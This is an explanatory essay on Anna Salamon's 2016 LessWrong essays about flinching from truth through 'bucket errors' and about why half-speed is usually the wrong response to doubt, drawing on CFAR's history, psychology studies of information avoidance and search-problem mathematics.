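# Anna Salamon's 2016 essays on flinching from truth and acting under uncertainty

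## What are the two essays, and what were they answering?

In 2016 Anna Salamon published two short essays on LessWrong, a community blog about improving human reasoning. Salamon had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. Both essays are about small mental habits of the kind CFAR tries to change in its workshops.

"The correct response to uncertainty is *not* half-speed" is about how people who start to doubt a course of action often continue it with less effort. Salamon did this when she slowed from 60 to 30 miles an hour on a road where she feared she had already passed her hotel. She argues that it is usually better to continue at full effort, change course, or stop briefly to decide between the two.

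*"Flinching away from truth" is often about protecting the epistemology* discusses why people flinch, or turn away quickly and often half-consciously, from a thought or a piece of information. "Epistemology" here means a person's whole way of forming beliefs. Salamon argues that people who flinch are often trying to avoid a false belief rather than choosing comfort over truth. They have treated several separate questions as one, a mistake she calls a bucket error, so they sense that accepting the fact would force a false conclusion on them.

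### The essays' readers

GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors LessWrong, dates the half-speed essay to 15 January 2016, and the December archive of GreaterWrong (2016) dates the flinching essay to 20 December. LessWrong users vote posts up and down, and in GreaterWrong's ranking of everything posted in 2016, the half-speed essay is first with 262 points and the flinching essay third with 228, while the fiftieth post has 38. Other snapshots of the archive show 277 and 243 for the two essays, since people keep voting for years. Points measure approval among registered users, so they give only a rough idea of how many people read a post. They also accumulated slowly. The half-speed essay had 65 points when an early commenter, who thought its point not very novel, was surprised by the score.

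Links are perhaps better evidence of the half-speed essay's reach. Posts and comments citing it date from January 2016 to May 2024, on subjects including signing up for cryonics, wild animal welfare and overwork among people who want to do good.

LessWrong was in poor shape when the essays appeared. In November 2016, in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, Salamon complained that the community no longer had one place where a writer could assume that everyone had read the same posts and would answer the same arguments. Its readers had scattered to other blogs. A survey of this "diaspora" that year drew 3,083 responses, more than double the previous count. The respondents were volunteers, so the results describe the people who chose to answer. *Calibration Question And Probability Question Analysis*, a write-up of the results, reports that the typical respondent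 was in their twenties or thirties and that 83.5% were male.

### Why CFAR tied reasoning to risk

Before CFAR, Salamon worked on the dangers of AI at the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She and its director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote a book chapter on whether machine intelligence might one day grow explosively. CFAR grew out of the institute's projects on reasoning. CFAR's *Mission* page lists Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as its founders. Galef was president until 2016, when Salamon took over, according to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* entry.

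The idea that poor reasoning contributes to existential risk is older than CFAR. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) started by observing that hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, and that whoever did it would probably be surprised to find out. If that is right, a catastrophe is likely to result from a mistake, and ordinary errors of judgment are among the dangers. CFAR gives a similar reason for its work. It says that human intelligence will be behind most of the coming century's big problems, including AI, and that more powerful tools make each mistake more harmful.

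In the comments under *Why CFAR's Mission?* (AnnaSalamon, 2016), a reader asked about training politicians. Salamon replied that CFAR looked for people with a high product of two things: how much good they would do if they thought well, and how easily CFAR could help them think well. She said a technical background seemed to help with both. Another reader asked why CFAR taught in four-day residential workshops instead of weekly classes. Salamon answered that CFAR had tried sessions of one hour, three hours and a day, but people at the residential events gave higher scores when asked whether they were glad they had come. She said they also became more willing to question whether problems they considered insoluble really were. The scores are weak evidence that people reasoned better afterwards. When pressed for large real-world problems that alumni had solved, Salamon said there was not much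 to point to yet.

By December 2016 the priority was explicit. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon wrote that poor collective thinking held back efforts to make AI safe more than any shortage of supporters did. Some readers disliked the change. One past participant had attended partly because CFAR looked separate from MIRI. Another worried that students would feel pressure to accept that AI safety matters before thinking it through for themselves. This is a serious worry for a school of reasoning, and Salamon struggled to answer it briefly. When Zolayvar (2016) raised the change of mission in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, Salamon objected to the wording and offered "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", adding that she had not yet found a clear way to say it. The flinching essay appeared four days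 later.

There was also a more personal reason for teaching people to handle frightening thoughts. Anyone who works on AI risk has to form some view of AI timelines, or how soon AI will match or exceed human abilities across most work. In a later Q&A, *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA happening now*, a CFAR staff member said that thinking about such futures was profoundly disorienting, typically worse than losing a deeply held childhood religion, and that people kept failing at it in the same few ways.

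### The advice to face what hurts

Motivated reasoning is thinking steered by what a person wants to be true or wants to do, and not only by the evidence. *Don't Flinch Away*, a 2011 text written for readers new to AI risk, illustrates it with Hiroo Onoda, the Japanese soldier who held out for almost thirty years after the Second World War. Onoda's training had made defeat unthinkable, so he turned away from the evidence that Japan had lost.

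On LessWrong, the standard remedy for flinching from truth was a kind of courage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, had described it in October 2007 in *Avoiding Your Belief's Real Weak Points*. He had grown up among Orthodox Jews who often questioned their faith, but mostly at points where they knew a good defence. They would happily question the seven days of creation and the age of the universe, but did not dwell on God killing the firstborn of Egypt. Yudkowsky thought this was more instinct than training, and that people avoid the weak points of a belief for the same reason they keep their hands off a hot stove. He therefore advised doubters to close their eyes, grit their teeth and "deliberately think about whatever hurts the most", while repeating some lines by the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin that begin "What is true is already so. Owning up to it doesn't make it worse."

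Salamon had followed this advice. In the flinching essay, she recalls that she used to disapprove of her flinches, assume they served no good purpose, and try to force herself to think about the painful thing. Later, she began looking first for the purpose a flinch served.

Readers disagree about Gendlin's lines. Some object that owning up to a truth clearly does make things worse for a while. Others reply that the lines mean only that knowing a fact doesn't make the fact itself any worse, which seems correct. The flinching essay is about the conclusions a person draws after admitting a fact, which may be false. Gendlin's lines give no reassurance about those, because a false conclusion is not "already so".

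### Leave a Line of Retreat

Yudkowsky also had a gentler technique, which Salamon names as related in the flinching essay. *Leave a Line of Retreat* dates from 25 February 2008, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Leave a Line of Retreat*. The title comes from Sun Tzu's advice to leave a surrounded enemy a way out. Yudkowsky applies this to one's own beliefs, arguing that people will give up a belief more easily if they can see what they would do without it.

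The order of the steps matters. First the person admits which idea scares them. Then they assume it is true, set aside every reason it can't be, and picture in detail what the world would be like and what they would do. They weigh the evidence only after that. Yudkowsky's example is a worker who fears losing their job. They should calculate how long their savings would last, look at the local job market and plan their next move, and will then be ready to judge how likely the layoff is. Picturing the idea as true doesn't mean admitting that it probably is, and the estimate still has to come from all the evidence on both sides.

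Yudkowsky says he hopes that imagining an uncomfortable state of affairs takes less courage than asking how likely it is, but he offers no test of this. He does point out that people tend to get over things better than they expect, giving the example of new quadriplegics, who are less sad after six months than they had predicted. He also admits that the technique is hard, since people's first impulse is to argue with an uncomfortable idea. When LessWrong reran the essay, a reader complained that visualizing another reality is not much of an argument and would persuade only someone who had no reasons for their belief. This objection misses the purpose of the exercise, which is to make it bearable to consider the arguments fairly. The exercise succeeds if a person does that, even if they keep their old belief.

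One of Yudkowsky's examples is very close to Salamon's later argument. Some religious people say that without God there could be no morality. Yudkowsky writes that if they honestly pictured themselves as atheists, they would notice that they wouldn't go around slaughtering babies. The exercise comforts them, but it also separates the question of whether God exists from the question of whether they would still be decent. As long as they link the two, refusing to doubt God is a way of holding on to something true and important. Yudkowsky treats this as a case of fear, while Salamon's 2016 essay would treat it as a case of muddled questions. Reassurance or nerve would help if the problem is fear, but if the questions are muddled, somebody has to find the false link between them.

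### Salamon's essay of 2010

Salamon had written about a similar idea six years earlier, in *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*. The essay begins by distinguishing between avoiding a thought because the conclusion might be unpleasant and avoiding it because the conclusion might be wrong. For the second reason, a believer won't question their religion in case they lose a true faith and end up damned, and someone with a rule against walking alone at night won't examine the rule in case they argue themselves into danger. Salamon herself hesitated over Pascal's wager and the argument that the world is a simulation, for fear of becoming disoriented and coming to believe mistaken things.

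She then grants that such people have a point, because explicit reasoning, the kind a person can put into words, often goes badly wrong. Her examples include most early Communists and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber. She suggests that Kaczynski's beliefs were about as crazy as most people's, but that he, unlike most people, acted on them. Most people avoid the harm their theories could do because they act from habit, feeling and imitation instead.

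The first commenter to object thought the examples showed the harm done by stated values, since people who die in religious wars are putting an ideal above their own interests. Michael Vassar, whom Salamon credits with many of the essay's points, replied that unusually explicit reasoning does get people killed in religious wars. Neither side offered data, and the examples fit both readings.

Salamon's remedy in 2010 was to learn where one's reasoning can be trusted. She compares reasoning to a friend who is often wrong. People who know such a friend's limits don't need to silence the friend, because they can listen and discount what they hear. She therefore advises studying the track records of different ways of predicting, approaching a question from several angles, building safeguards into plans, and keeping gut expectations in view when they conflict with theory. She concedes in a footnote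 that studies suggest people cannot discount a source in this way even when they know it is unreliable, and replies only that keeping explicit track of when the friend is right ought to help.

Another footnote is closest to the 2016 essay on flinching. People may fear that part of them will use a new belief to justify something they don't want overall. A former smoker might avoid a study on the benefits of nicotine for fear of using it as an excuse to start again. The study may be accurate. The problem is the step from "nicotine has some benefits" to "I should smoke", and a former smoker who can't yet block that step has some reason to avoid the study. In 2010 this was one item in a list of other reasons for not thinking, but the flinching essay builds its whole case on steps of this kind.

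Salamon also anticipated the half-speed essay in 2010, when she wrote that people who face conflicting arguments should notice their confusion and look for more information, rather than give up or take a vote. A driver who halves their speed because of doubt is in effect taking a vote among the arguments.

The half-speed essay also touches on the common belief that start-up founders must be irrationally certain of success, because otherwise they could only "kind-of work" on the company. In early 2012, just as CFAR was starting, Salamon was unsure that it was worthwhile, and so she kind-of worked on it. If doubt always reduced effort like this, anyone who wanted to work hard would have a motive to avoid looking at their doubts, and getting things done would require motivated reasoning. She suggests that a writer who isn't sure they are the right person to write a document can still write at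 full force for a fixed time, then pause and evaluate.

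## Why would someone reject a true fact to protect their own thinking?

The flinching essay opens with a girl who wants to be a writer. She shows her teacher a story in which she has spelled "ocean" as "oshun". When the teacher points out the mistake, the girl denies it. The teacher explains the spelling rule and adds that it's better to face mistakes even though they hurt. The girl bursts into tears and hides in a closet, repeating that she did not misspell the word and that she can too be a writer.

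Salamon imagines a girl who wants to be a writer and whose teacher corrects her spelling of a word. Nobody has mentioned whether she could be a writer, but the girl keeps three questions in one bucket: whether she spelled the word correctly, whether she can write well, and whether she may pursue her ambition. The bucket has room for only one answer, so accepting the correction would change all three from yes to no. She would learn how to spell one word and give up writing for no good reason. As long as the questions share a bucket, denying the mistake is the smaller error. If she kept them in separate buckets, she could accept the correction and carry on writing.

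One reader restated the argument in propositional logic, and the restatement is now in the *Bucket Errors* chapter of CFAR's workshop handbook. Let X be "I misspelled 'ocean'" and Y be "I can't be a writer".

1. The girl believes, probably without noticing, that X implies Y.
2. Her teacher gives her good evidence for X.
3. X and "X implies Y" together lead to Y.
4. Y is unacceptable to her, and it is also false.
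5. She therefore denies X.

Her logic is valid. Anyone who is sure that X implies Y, and sure that Y is false, should conclude that X is false. But the dictionary supports X and little supports "X implies Y", so she should drop the implication instead. She can't do that until she knows she believes it.

Denial can be the lesser error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that knowing how to spell "ocean" is worth 1 point to the girl and continuing to write is worth 100.

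| What the girl does | Spelling | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the mistake | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Accepts it and gives up writing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accepts it and keeps writing | 1 | 100 | 101 |

If accepting the correction makes her give up with probability p, its expected value is 1 + 100(1 − p), so denial is better whenever p is above 1%. The best outcome is still the last row, and she can reach it reliably only by separating the questions. This calculation also covers only one correction. A girl who denies every mistake will lose many more points and probably won't become much of a writer.

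Salamon suspects that many flinches, perhaps most, work like this. In another example, Adam is dieting and doesn't want to hear studies suggesting that his diet is unhealthy, because he needs to stay motivated. Fred avoids noticing that he is cleverer than most of his classmates, because he might then stop respecting them. As a child, Salamon was afraid to consider giving some of her allowance to poor people, because she thought that by the same argument she might have to give all of it.

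### The harm a flinch does

A flinch can do damage even when it protects a good decision. In 2008 Salamon was trying to save money but wanted a pizza. She felt an urge to buy it very quickly, before she could notice that it would cost money. She explains that buying the pizza might well have been the right choice, but that part of her expected the rest of her to reason badly and rule it out. When she noticed the urge, she promised herself that she would buy the pizza if she still wanted it after thinking it over, and her reluctance to think vanished immediately.

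Salamon compares the hurried purchase to a bad fix for a computer program. A programmer tests a program with the input 0, which should give 7, and gets 5. Adding 2 to the output would make the program pass the test, but the original fault would remain, and the added 2 might spoil answers that used to be right. Similarly, someone who distorts their beliefs about money to get one pizza may make worse decisions about money later. Salamon thinks this lasting disorder is the main harm of flinching, more than whatever the person gains or loses at the time.

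The promise of pizza matters for a similar reason. If Salamon thought the question through and then always denied herself what she wanted, she would have a motive to avoid thinking next time. So she tries to follow a policy that keeps her willing to look at information. This can mean getting the pizza even when the careful answer is slightly against it, because she accepts some worse choices for the sake of clearer thinking later.

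### Salamon's procedure

Salamon now deals with a flinch in five steps.

1. She notices that she doesn't want to take in some piece of information that is probably accurate.
2. She asks herself what would be bad about knowing it.
3. She lists the decisions that the information would not force on her.
4. She promises herself time to get those decisions right separately, after she has considered the information.
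5. She checks whether the thought still repels her. If it does, she looks for another reason and repeats the steps. Once the reluctance has gone, she thinks the matter through bit by bit.

For the second step, she sometimes pictures a magic button that would make her take in the information. She reaches towards it and counts down from three, telling herself she really will press it unless she has an objection. Usually a worry, word or image comes to mind. For example, she might worry that if she filled in some forms wrongly, she'll have to redo them. She can then work out whether the forms are wrong and decide afterwards whether to redo them.

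When Salamon feels only a vague aversion, she tries out explanations, such as extra work or embarrassment, and watches for one that makes the feeling briefly stronger. This method comes from *Focusing* by Eugene Gendlin, the psychotherapist whose lines Yudkowsky had recommended to doubters. One reader of the essay found the book hard to take because Gendlin seemed to think that the body stores knowledge in its muscles and bones. Another replied that the method doesn't depend on that idea. People often sense that a phrase isn't quite what they meant before they can say why, and they use that sense to find a better one.

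The fourth step works only if the promise is believable. Someone who promises to decide separately and then lets the new fact settle everything will have good reason to flinch next time. Salamon also says she can finish in a few minutes only because she has become good at introspection, so a beginner may find it much harder.

### Buckets or arrows?

Several readers thought buckets were the wrong metaphor. One preferred a chain of causes, such as "I spelled the word wrong, so I can't write, so I can't be a writer." Each step is a claim the girl could test, while a bucket doesn't show which belief leads to which. The same reader pointed out that people who are asked what would be bad about knowing something usually answer "because then Y", which is already a step in such a chain. Others replied that the girl probably never reasoned through these steps and may not have realized that there were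 three questions.

Arrows seem more useful for repairing the error, since they point to the claim that needs checking. But buckets explain why good news spreads too, which a single arrow from failure to despair does not. In one of CFAR's examples, Kieran wears new clothes to work and glows after a colleague's compliment, but later feels something like panic when someone else grimaces. Both reactions make sense if one bucket holds both "is this a nice outfit?" and "do people like me?"

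CFAR also warns that people can have too many buckets. The young writer could put each criticism in its own bucket and never notice that her teachers kept saying the same thing. One workshop graduate with low self-esteem had filed every compliment and friendly conversation separately and had no bucket for "am I well-liked?" After deliberately grouping these memories, the graduate reported better mood and self-esteem. Spelling has some bearing on writing, so CFAR suggests imagining pipes between the buckets and asking how strongly one thing indicates the other.

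### When the link is real

Salamon's advice is easiest to apply when the feared conclusion is plainly false. It is harder to apply to her example of Carol, who avoids noticing a possible flaw in her start-up because she might lose the ability to work on it at full force. A reader objected that Carol can't separate whether the start-up is flawed from how hard she should work on it, because she shouldn't be giving it everything if the flaw is fatal.

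If Carol's company turns out to have a fatal flaw, she should stop, and her flinch was protecting a mistake. But so far she has only glimpsed a possible flaw. She still has to find out whether it exists, whether she can fix it, and whether the company is worth continuing if she can't. A reply in the same discussion treats smoking the same way. A smoker can accept that smoking harms their health and separately ask whether it is worth it overall. The harm then counts towards the decision without settling it.

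Another reader described losing their religion. They had known they would lose most of their social life and the respect of most people who knew them, and they said they could not have prevented this. Salamon's Don won't question God in case morality turns out to be pointless, but he can separate the two questions and keep his morality. This reader had no false conclusion to discard, because the losses were real. Salamon's procedure might still help such a person tell which losses are certain and which they only fear, but it can't prevent the certain ones, so they also need some of the courage that Yudkowsky recommended.

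The same reader questioned why the essay's title presents flinching as a way of protecting the "epistemology", when a flinch might serve any goal. Fred, for example, wants to treat his classmates well, which is admirable but has little to do with forming accurate beliefs. Another commenter gave an example that sounds like ordinary motivated reasoning. They admitted not wanting to search the literature for their own research idea, because it would be awful to find that someone else had thought of it first.

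A later commenter saw the essay as a description of conflation and proposed the title "'Flinching away from truth' is often caused by internal conflation". Salamon said this was much better, or at least that she agreed with it more after some years of reflection. The new title makes a more modest claim, keeping the idea that people who flinch have often treated separate questions as one but dropping the idea that they flinch to keep their beliefs accurate. LessWrong's entry on bucket errors likewise compares them with equivocation, the fallacy of using one word in two senses.

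### Solution aversion

CFAR says that its staff came up with the concept of bucket errors and that it has no formal research behind it, although most alumni found that it rang true. Salamon calls her causal stories mostly guesswork. But psychologists have studied some closely related behaviour.

In politics, people may doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this in four studies, three on the environment and one on crime. In one experiment, they showed people a scientific forecast of rising temperatures and a policy to address it. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the policy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was a free-market solution. The choice of policy made little difference among Democrats. The crime study found a similar bias among supporters of gun control, who played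 down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

This closely resembles the logical form above. X is "the climate is warming", Y is "the government must regulate", and people who reject Y also reject X. Offering a different remedy weakens the link, and more people then accept the fact. But the experiment doesn't show that anyone was protecting the accuracy of their beliefs. Participants might instead have taken the regulation as a sign that the text was partisan, and so trusted its forecast less.

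Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policies among Democrats, independents and Republicans, but they note that dislike of the policies could be causing the disbelief. Surveys can't show which causes the other. Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) provide better evidence in *Solution spillover*. In their four new experiments, issues that hadn't divided the parties began to do so once the researchers paired them with a liberal or conservative solution. Campbell and Kay also wrote the earlier paper on solution aversion, so these experiments extend their own work and don't independently replicate it.

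The new experiments also found the reverse effect, with people exaggerating a problem when they liked its solution. This fits the picture of a single bucket, in which a welcome answer to one question spreads to the others. It fits the protective story badly, because someone who exaggerates a problem is believing what suits them rather than fending off a false conclusion.

### Avoiding medical news

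Medical research comes closer to flinching as Salamon describes it, because participants choose whether to learn a fact about themselves. In *Evidence that Mental Contrasting Reduces Health Information Avoidance*, Yang, King and colleagues (2023) cite a national survey of 3,630 people in which 39% would rather not know their chance of getting cancer. They write that people avoid information because it may threaten a belief, oblige them to act, or cause unpleasant feelings. Salamon's theory is mainly about the first two motives.

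In *Reducing Information Avoidance Through Affirmation*, Howell and Shepperd (2012) tested whether people would avoid less information if they first felt good about themselves. They ran three studies with about 100 students each. Every student named a trait they valued, such as honesty, and then wrote about a time they had shown it. The control group wrote about a time a friend had shown it instead. The students then learned about an invented disease, filled in a risk calculator and chose whether to see their result. In the first study, students who had written about themselves were less likely to refuse to see it than those who had written about a friend.

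The second study is the most relevant to Salamon's procedure. According to *The Psychology of Health Screening*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, the researchers told some students that a high-risk result would legally oblige them to have a hospital examination, and only advised the others to have one. Students in the second group could learn their risk and still refuse the examination, the kind of freedom Salamon promises herself. In the control condition, students avoided the result more when it might oblige them to act. Writing about their own good qualities removed this difference.

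However, the association's press release, *Self-affirmation May Break Down Resistance to Medical Screening*, describes the two groups as facing an easy or an onerous examination. If that is the better description, the study is more about how onerous the next step is than about whether the fact forces it. Either way, the obligation was real within the experiment, so the students who avoided it weren't making a bucket error. *Behavioral Obligation and Information Avoidance*, by Howell and Shepperd as well, is also about people who avoid information that might commit them to something unpleasant.

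In the third study, the disease was either treatable with pills or untreatable. Students in the control condition refused the result almost twice as often when the disease was untreatable, while those who had affirmed themselves seldom refused in either case. Affirmation may have loosened a link between "I might be ill" and "I am not all right", as Salamon's theory would suggest, or it may simply have cheered people up enough to bear bad news. The studies don't distinguish between these explanations.

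Self-affirmation has done poorly in some other settings. Lyons, Farhart and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, combined studies by separate teams and found almost no effect on political attitudes and beliefs, even among people who should benefit according to the theory. Their pooled estimate was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.006). They had asked colleagues for unpublished studies, which are more likely to be failures, so the collection may be somewhat too pessimistic. A large experiment with sex workers in Senegal, *Can Self-affirmation Encourage HIV-Prevention* (2023), found no evidence that affirmation improved HIV prevention. Neither project repeated the 2012 design, so they cast more doubt on affirmation as a general remedy for defensiveness than on the specific finding that it reduces avoidance of test results.

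*Reducing Health-Information Avoidance Through Contemplation* (2013) is a closer test of Salamon's question about what would be bad about knowing. Howell and Shepperd found that people were more willing to learn their risk of cardiovascular disease after listing and rating their reasons for seeking or avoiding the information. This supports her second step, at least for people who also consider the reasons for knowing.

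Yang and colleagues then asked 171 people to list three reasons to learn their risk of melanoma, a skin cancer, and three reasons not to. They asked another 183 to picture their greatest fear about ignoring the risk and what they could lose by doing so. In the first group, 23.4% refused to learn their risk, compared with 12% in the second. These figures exclude 80 people who gave nonsensical answers; including them narrowed the gap to 22.7% versus 14.8%. In *Improving Financial Management via Contemplation*, a study of debt, a video about the drawbacks of avoidance and the benefits of looking similarly cut refusals from 18.52% to 9.8% among 342 people.

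Salamon's procedure includes asking what would be bad about knowing a fact, but not what would be bad about not knowing it. These studies suggest that asking the second question also helps. None of them tested her third and fourth steps, in which a person lists the decisions that a fact doesn't force and promises to make them separately.

### A rival account

*Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, explains flinching without relying on muddled questions. Reinforcement learning means doing more of whatever turned out better than expected and less of whatever turned out worse. This works well for learning how to act, since someone mauled on a trip to lion country should become less keen on such trips. It would work terribly for learning how to see, because recognizing a lion is frightening, and someone whose eyesight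 learned from reward would gradually stop recognizing lions and get eaten. Alexander suggests that the brain mostly restricts this kind of learning to actions, but that it sometimes spreads to thinking, and people then learn to avoid painful conclusions as they would avoid painful places.

On Alexander's account, the girl denies her mistake because admitting mistakes has felt bad before. She doesn't need to believe anything false about her future as a writer. Howell and Shepperd's third study seems to support this account, because people avoided the result more when the disease was untreatable, even though a result that nobody can act on forces few decisions. Salamon's pizza example fits both accounts. Her promise separated "this costs money" from "I can't have it", but it also meant that thinking would no longer end in disappointment.

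The two accounts make different predictions. If Salamon is right, a flinch should fade as soon as the person sees that the feared conclusion doesn't follow, even if the fact remains unpleasant. If Alexander is right, the flinch is a habit that should weaken only after the person has faced such facts several times and found it bearable. An experiment could test this by showing some people that the conclusion doesn't follow, giving others repeated practice with unpleasant but harmless facts, and comparing how many in each group then choose to look at the fact they flinched from.

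## Why is half-speed usually the wrong answer to doubt, and when is it right?

In "The correct response to uncertainty is *not* half-speed", Salamon describes driving to a hotel on a long road with no turnings. She began to wonder whether she had passed it and should turn round, and for several minutes she drove at 30 miles per hour instead of 60. Then she realized that this was silly. If the hotel was ahead, she would reach it soonest at 60, and if it was behind her, she should be driving at 60 the other way. If it made sense to check a few more miles first, she should choose how many, cover them at 60 and then turn round.

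Salamon's explanation is that her mind had averaged two actions. A reader objected that a true average of forward and backward would have made her stop. That is right if the two are equally likely, but Salamon replied that a mind leaning 75% towards going forward would arrive at her actual speed:

0.75 × 60 mph forward + 0.25 × 60 mph backward = 30 mph forward

Some invented numbers illustrate the delay this causes. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the hotel is 10 miles ahead and a 25% chance that it is 10 miles behind. The driver tries one direction first and, if the hotel isn't there, turns round and drives the 20 miles to the other place at 60 mph.

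| First move | Time if hotel is ahead | Time if hotel is behind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead at 60 mph | 10 min | 30 min | 15 min |
| Ahead at 30 mph | 20 min | 40 min | 25 min |
| Back at 60 mph | 30 min | 10 min | 25 min |

Driving ahead at 30 takes 10 minutes longer than driving ahead at 60 wherever the hotel is, so it is the worse plan whatever the odds. The odds matter only for choosing a direction. If the hotel is more likely to be behind, the driver should turn back at once and still drive at 60.

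Salamon's slow driving was a half-speed response. Because of doubt, she continued with less effort instead of deciding whether to continue, stop or investigate. She soon noticed other cases, including her half-hearted start on CFAR. When a friend turned up unexpectedly while she had work to finish, she kind of spent time with the friend while feeling bad about the work. She half-wrote a document while worrying about whether to give it to someone else. She also reports hearing that beginners in parkour, the sport of running and jumping across obstacles, can't safely try certain jumps because they may abort after the last point at which stopping is safe. A half-attempt is apparently more dangerous than either jumping or staying put. One reader, unsure whether to keep a job or apply to graduate school, put a quarter of an effort into each until the employer fired them.

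Salamon would take a minute to decide whether to hand the document over. If she keeps it, working at full effort for a fixed time means she doesn't have to reopen the question at every sentence. It also gives the attempt a fair test. *Behavioral Differences in Mode-Switching Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on how machines should try out new actions, illustrates this with someone learning to ride a bicycle. A few moments of riding scattered at random through the day teach very little and disrupt other tasks. A long session lets the learner see how one movement leads to the next, and it has a clear end.

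### Is the mind really averaging?

Salamon inferred the averaging from watching herself, and her readers offered other explanations. One felt that half their brain was sure the hotel was ahead and half was sure it was behind, and that the two kept fighting over the steering wheel even after the driver had decided. Another thought that people mostly want relief from the pressure to act, so doing anything about a doubt quiets it. A third cited a then-new study in *Nature Neuroscience* that, by this reader's account, found that the brain runs competing movement plans together at the start of a movement. That gives some support for averaging in the control of an arm, but Salamon drove slowly for minutes, which is much longer than the start of a movement.

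How to stop going at half-speed depends on why someone does it. Someone who is averaging their options by mistake can stop once they see the arithmetic. If their doubts keep holding them back, they may first have to find out what the doubts are about. One reader's procedure is to respond to the urge to slow down by looking for an easier way to find out which option is right and, if the urge persists, to treat it as a sign of some distrust in the reasoning behind the choice.

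### When a compromise suits neither possibility

Another reader stated the general condition under which half-speed is wrong. There are two possible worlds, each with its own best action, and whatever probabilities a person gives to the two worlds, one of those two actions is the best available. The driver is in this position as long as there is no easy way to find out more.

In many other decisions, averaging can be right. A reader pointed out that this is so when the loss is squared distance, meaning that being twice as far off is four times as bad. If the hotel is either 10 miles ahead (75%) or 10 miles behind (25%), the place with the smallest average squared distance is 5 miles ahead. Its average is 75, compared with 100 for the likelier site. Stopping there doesn't help someone who needs a bed, because neither possible hotel site is there. But a host who expects either 10 or 20 guests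 may sensibly cook for 15, because being off by five meals is much less than half as bad as being off by ten.

Whether half effort on a project makes sense depends on how much of the full result it produces. If half a week's work produced 70% of what a full week would, someone with two equally promising projects would get more by splitting the week than by giving it all to one (140% against 100%). If half a week produced only 20%, splitting would give 40%. The case against half effort is therefore strongest for things that work only when done properly, such as a jump, and weaker for things like exercise or reading, where the first hour may be the most valuable.

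### How far to go before turning back

Driving a fixed distance at full speed still requires choosing the distance. In the comments, a reader posed this as a puzzle in which the hotel could be in either direction at any distance, and an adversary picks the distance after learning how the driver will search. The reader proposed going one step left, two steps right, three steps left and so on, which would take about 20,000 miles if each step is a mile and the hotel is 100 miles away. A second reader replied that the lengths should double each time, which keeps the total within about nine times the shortest path, or 900 miles in this example.

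Mathematicians have studied this since the 1960s as the linear search or cow-path problem, in which a cow looks for a gap in a fence in the dark. Langetepe and Gans (2025), in *Online Competitive Searching for Rays in the Half-plane*, explain where the nine comes from. The worst place for the target is just past a point where the searcher turned back, because the searcher then makes a longer trip the other way before returning. Suppose the driver goes 1, 2, 4 and 8 miles from the start on alternate sides, returning each time, and the hotel is a few yards past the 4-mile mark. The four trips cover 30 miles and reaching the hotel takes 4 more, for a total of 34 miles, or 8.5 times the direct distance. This ratio rises towards 9 for more distant hotels, and no plan fixed in advance can guarantee less. *Competitive Search in the Line and the Star with Predictions* (2023) credits Beck and Newman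 with first showing that doubling achieves the best possible ratio.

This research largely supports the comments. The reader who proposed doubling later added that the rule fails if the hotel can be extremely close to the start, on the side the driver doesn't try first. Langetepe and Gans avoid this problem by assuming a minimum distance. The reader also estimated that randomizing the first length would improve the result by a factor of about 2, since the adversary could no longer put the hotel just past a turning point. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) gives the best randomized ratio as about 4.6. It also gives plans for a searcher who has a rough forecast of the target's location, as Salamon did, and wants to limit the loss if the forecast is wrong.

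In the standard puzzle, the searcher always moves at the same speed, and their uncertainty affects only where they turn. Halving that speed would double the time every search takes, so a guarantee of taking at most nine times as long as the direct journey would become eighteen times.

### Slowing down to look

Readers most often objected that a driver who slows down is more likely to notice the hotel, a possibility the puzzle leaves out. According to *Evacuating from Eventually Emerging Targets on the Line* (2026), even variants with different speeds or costs for turning assume that a searcher who reaches the target detects it.

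Suppose the driver in the earlier example has a probability m of missing the hotel when going ahead at 60, and slowing to 30 halves that chance. A miss adds 40 minutes, because the driver goes 20 miles back to the other site and then 20 miles forward again. Since the hotel is ahead with a probability of 75%, slowing saves 0.75 × m/2 × 40 = 15m minutes of backtracking on average, but it adds 10 minutes to the drive. Slowing is therefore worthwhile only if m is more than two thirds. It saves 15 minutes of backtracking if the driver is certain to miss the hotel at 60, but only 3 if they would miss it one time in five.

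The driver can do better by slowing down only near where the hotel might be. Driving just the last mile at 30 adds a minute. If that halves the chance of missing the hotel, it is worth doing whenever that chance would otherwise be above about 7%.

*Linear Search with Probabilistic Detection and Variable Speeds* (Coleman and Morales-Ponce, 2025) studies a searcher on an endless road who always spots the target when moving slowly but may miss it when moving fast. In the paper's slow plan, the searcher covers new road slowly and hurries over road already checked. If the slow speed is half the fast one, this plan finds the target within about 11.9 times the time it would take to go straight there at full speed. By the paper's formulas, always going fast has a better guarantee only if each fast pass has at least a roughly 70% chance of spotting the target. It takes less doubt to justify slowing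 down here than in the example with two sites, partly because a searcher who misses the target on an endless road makes a much longer trip before passing it again.

So the objection is correct about many searches. Salamon replies that it doesn't apply to hers, because she was on a very long, empty country road with no buildings and wasn't studying the scenery. One commenter agreed that it would be rather difficult to miss a hotel on such a road.

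### Slowing down to think

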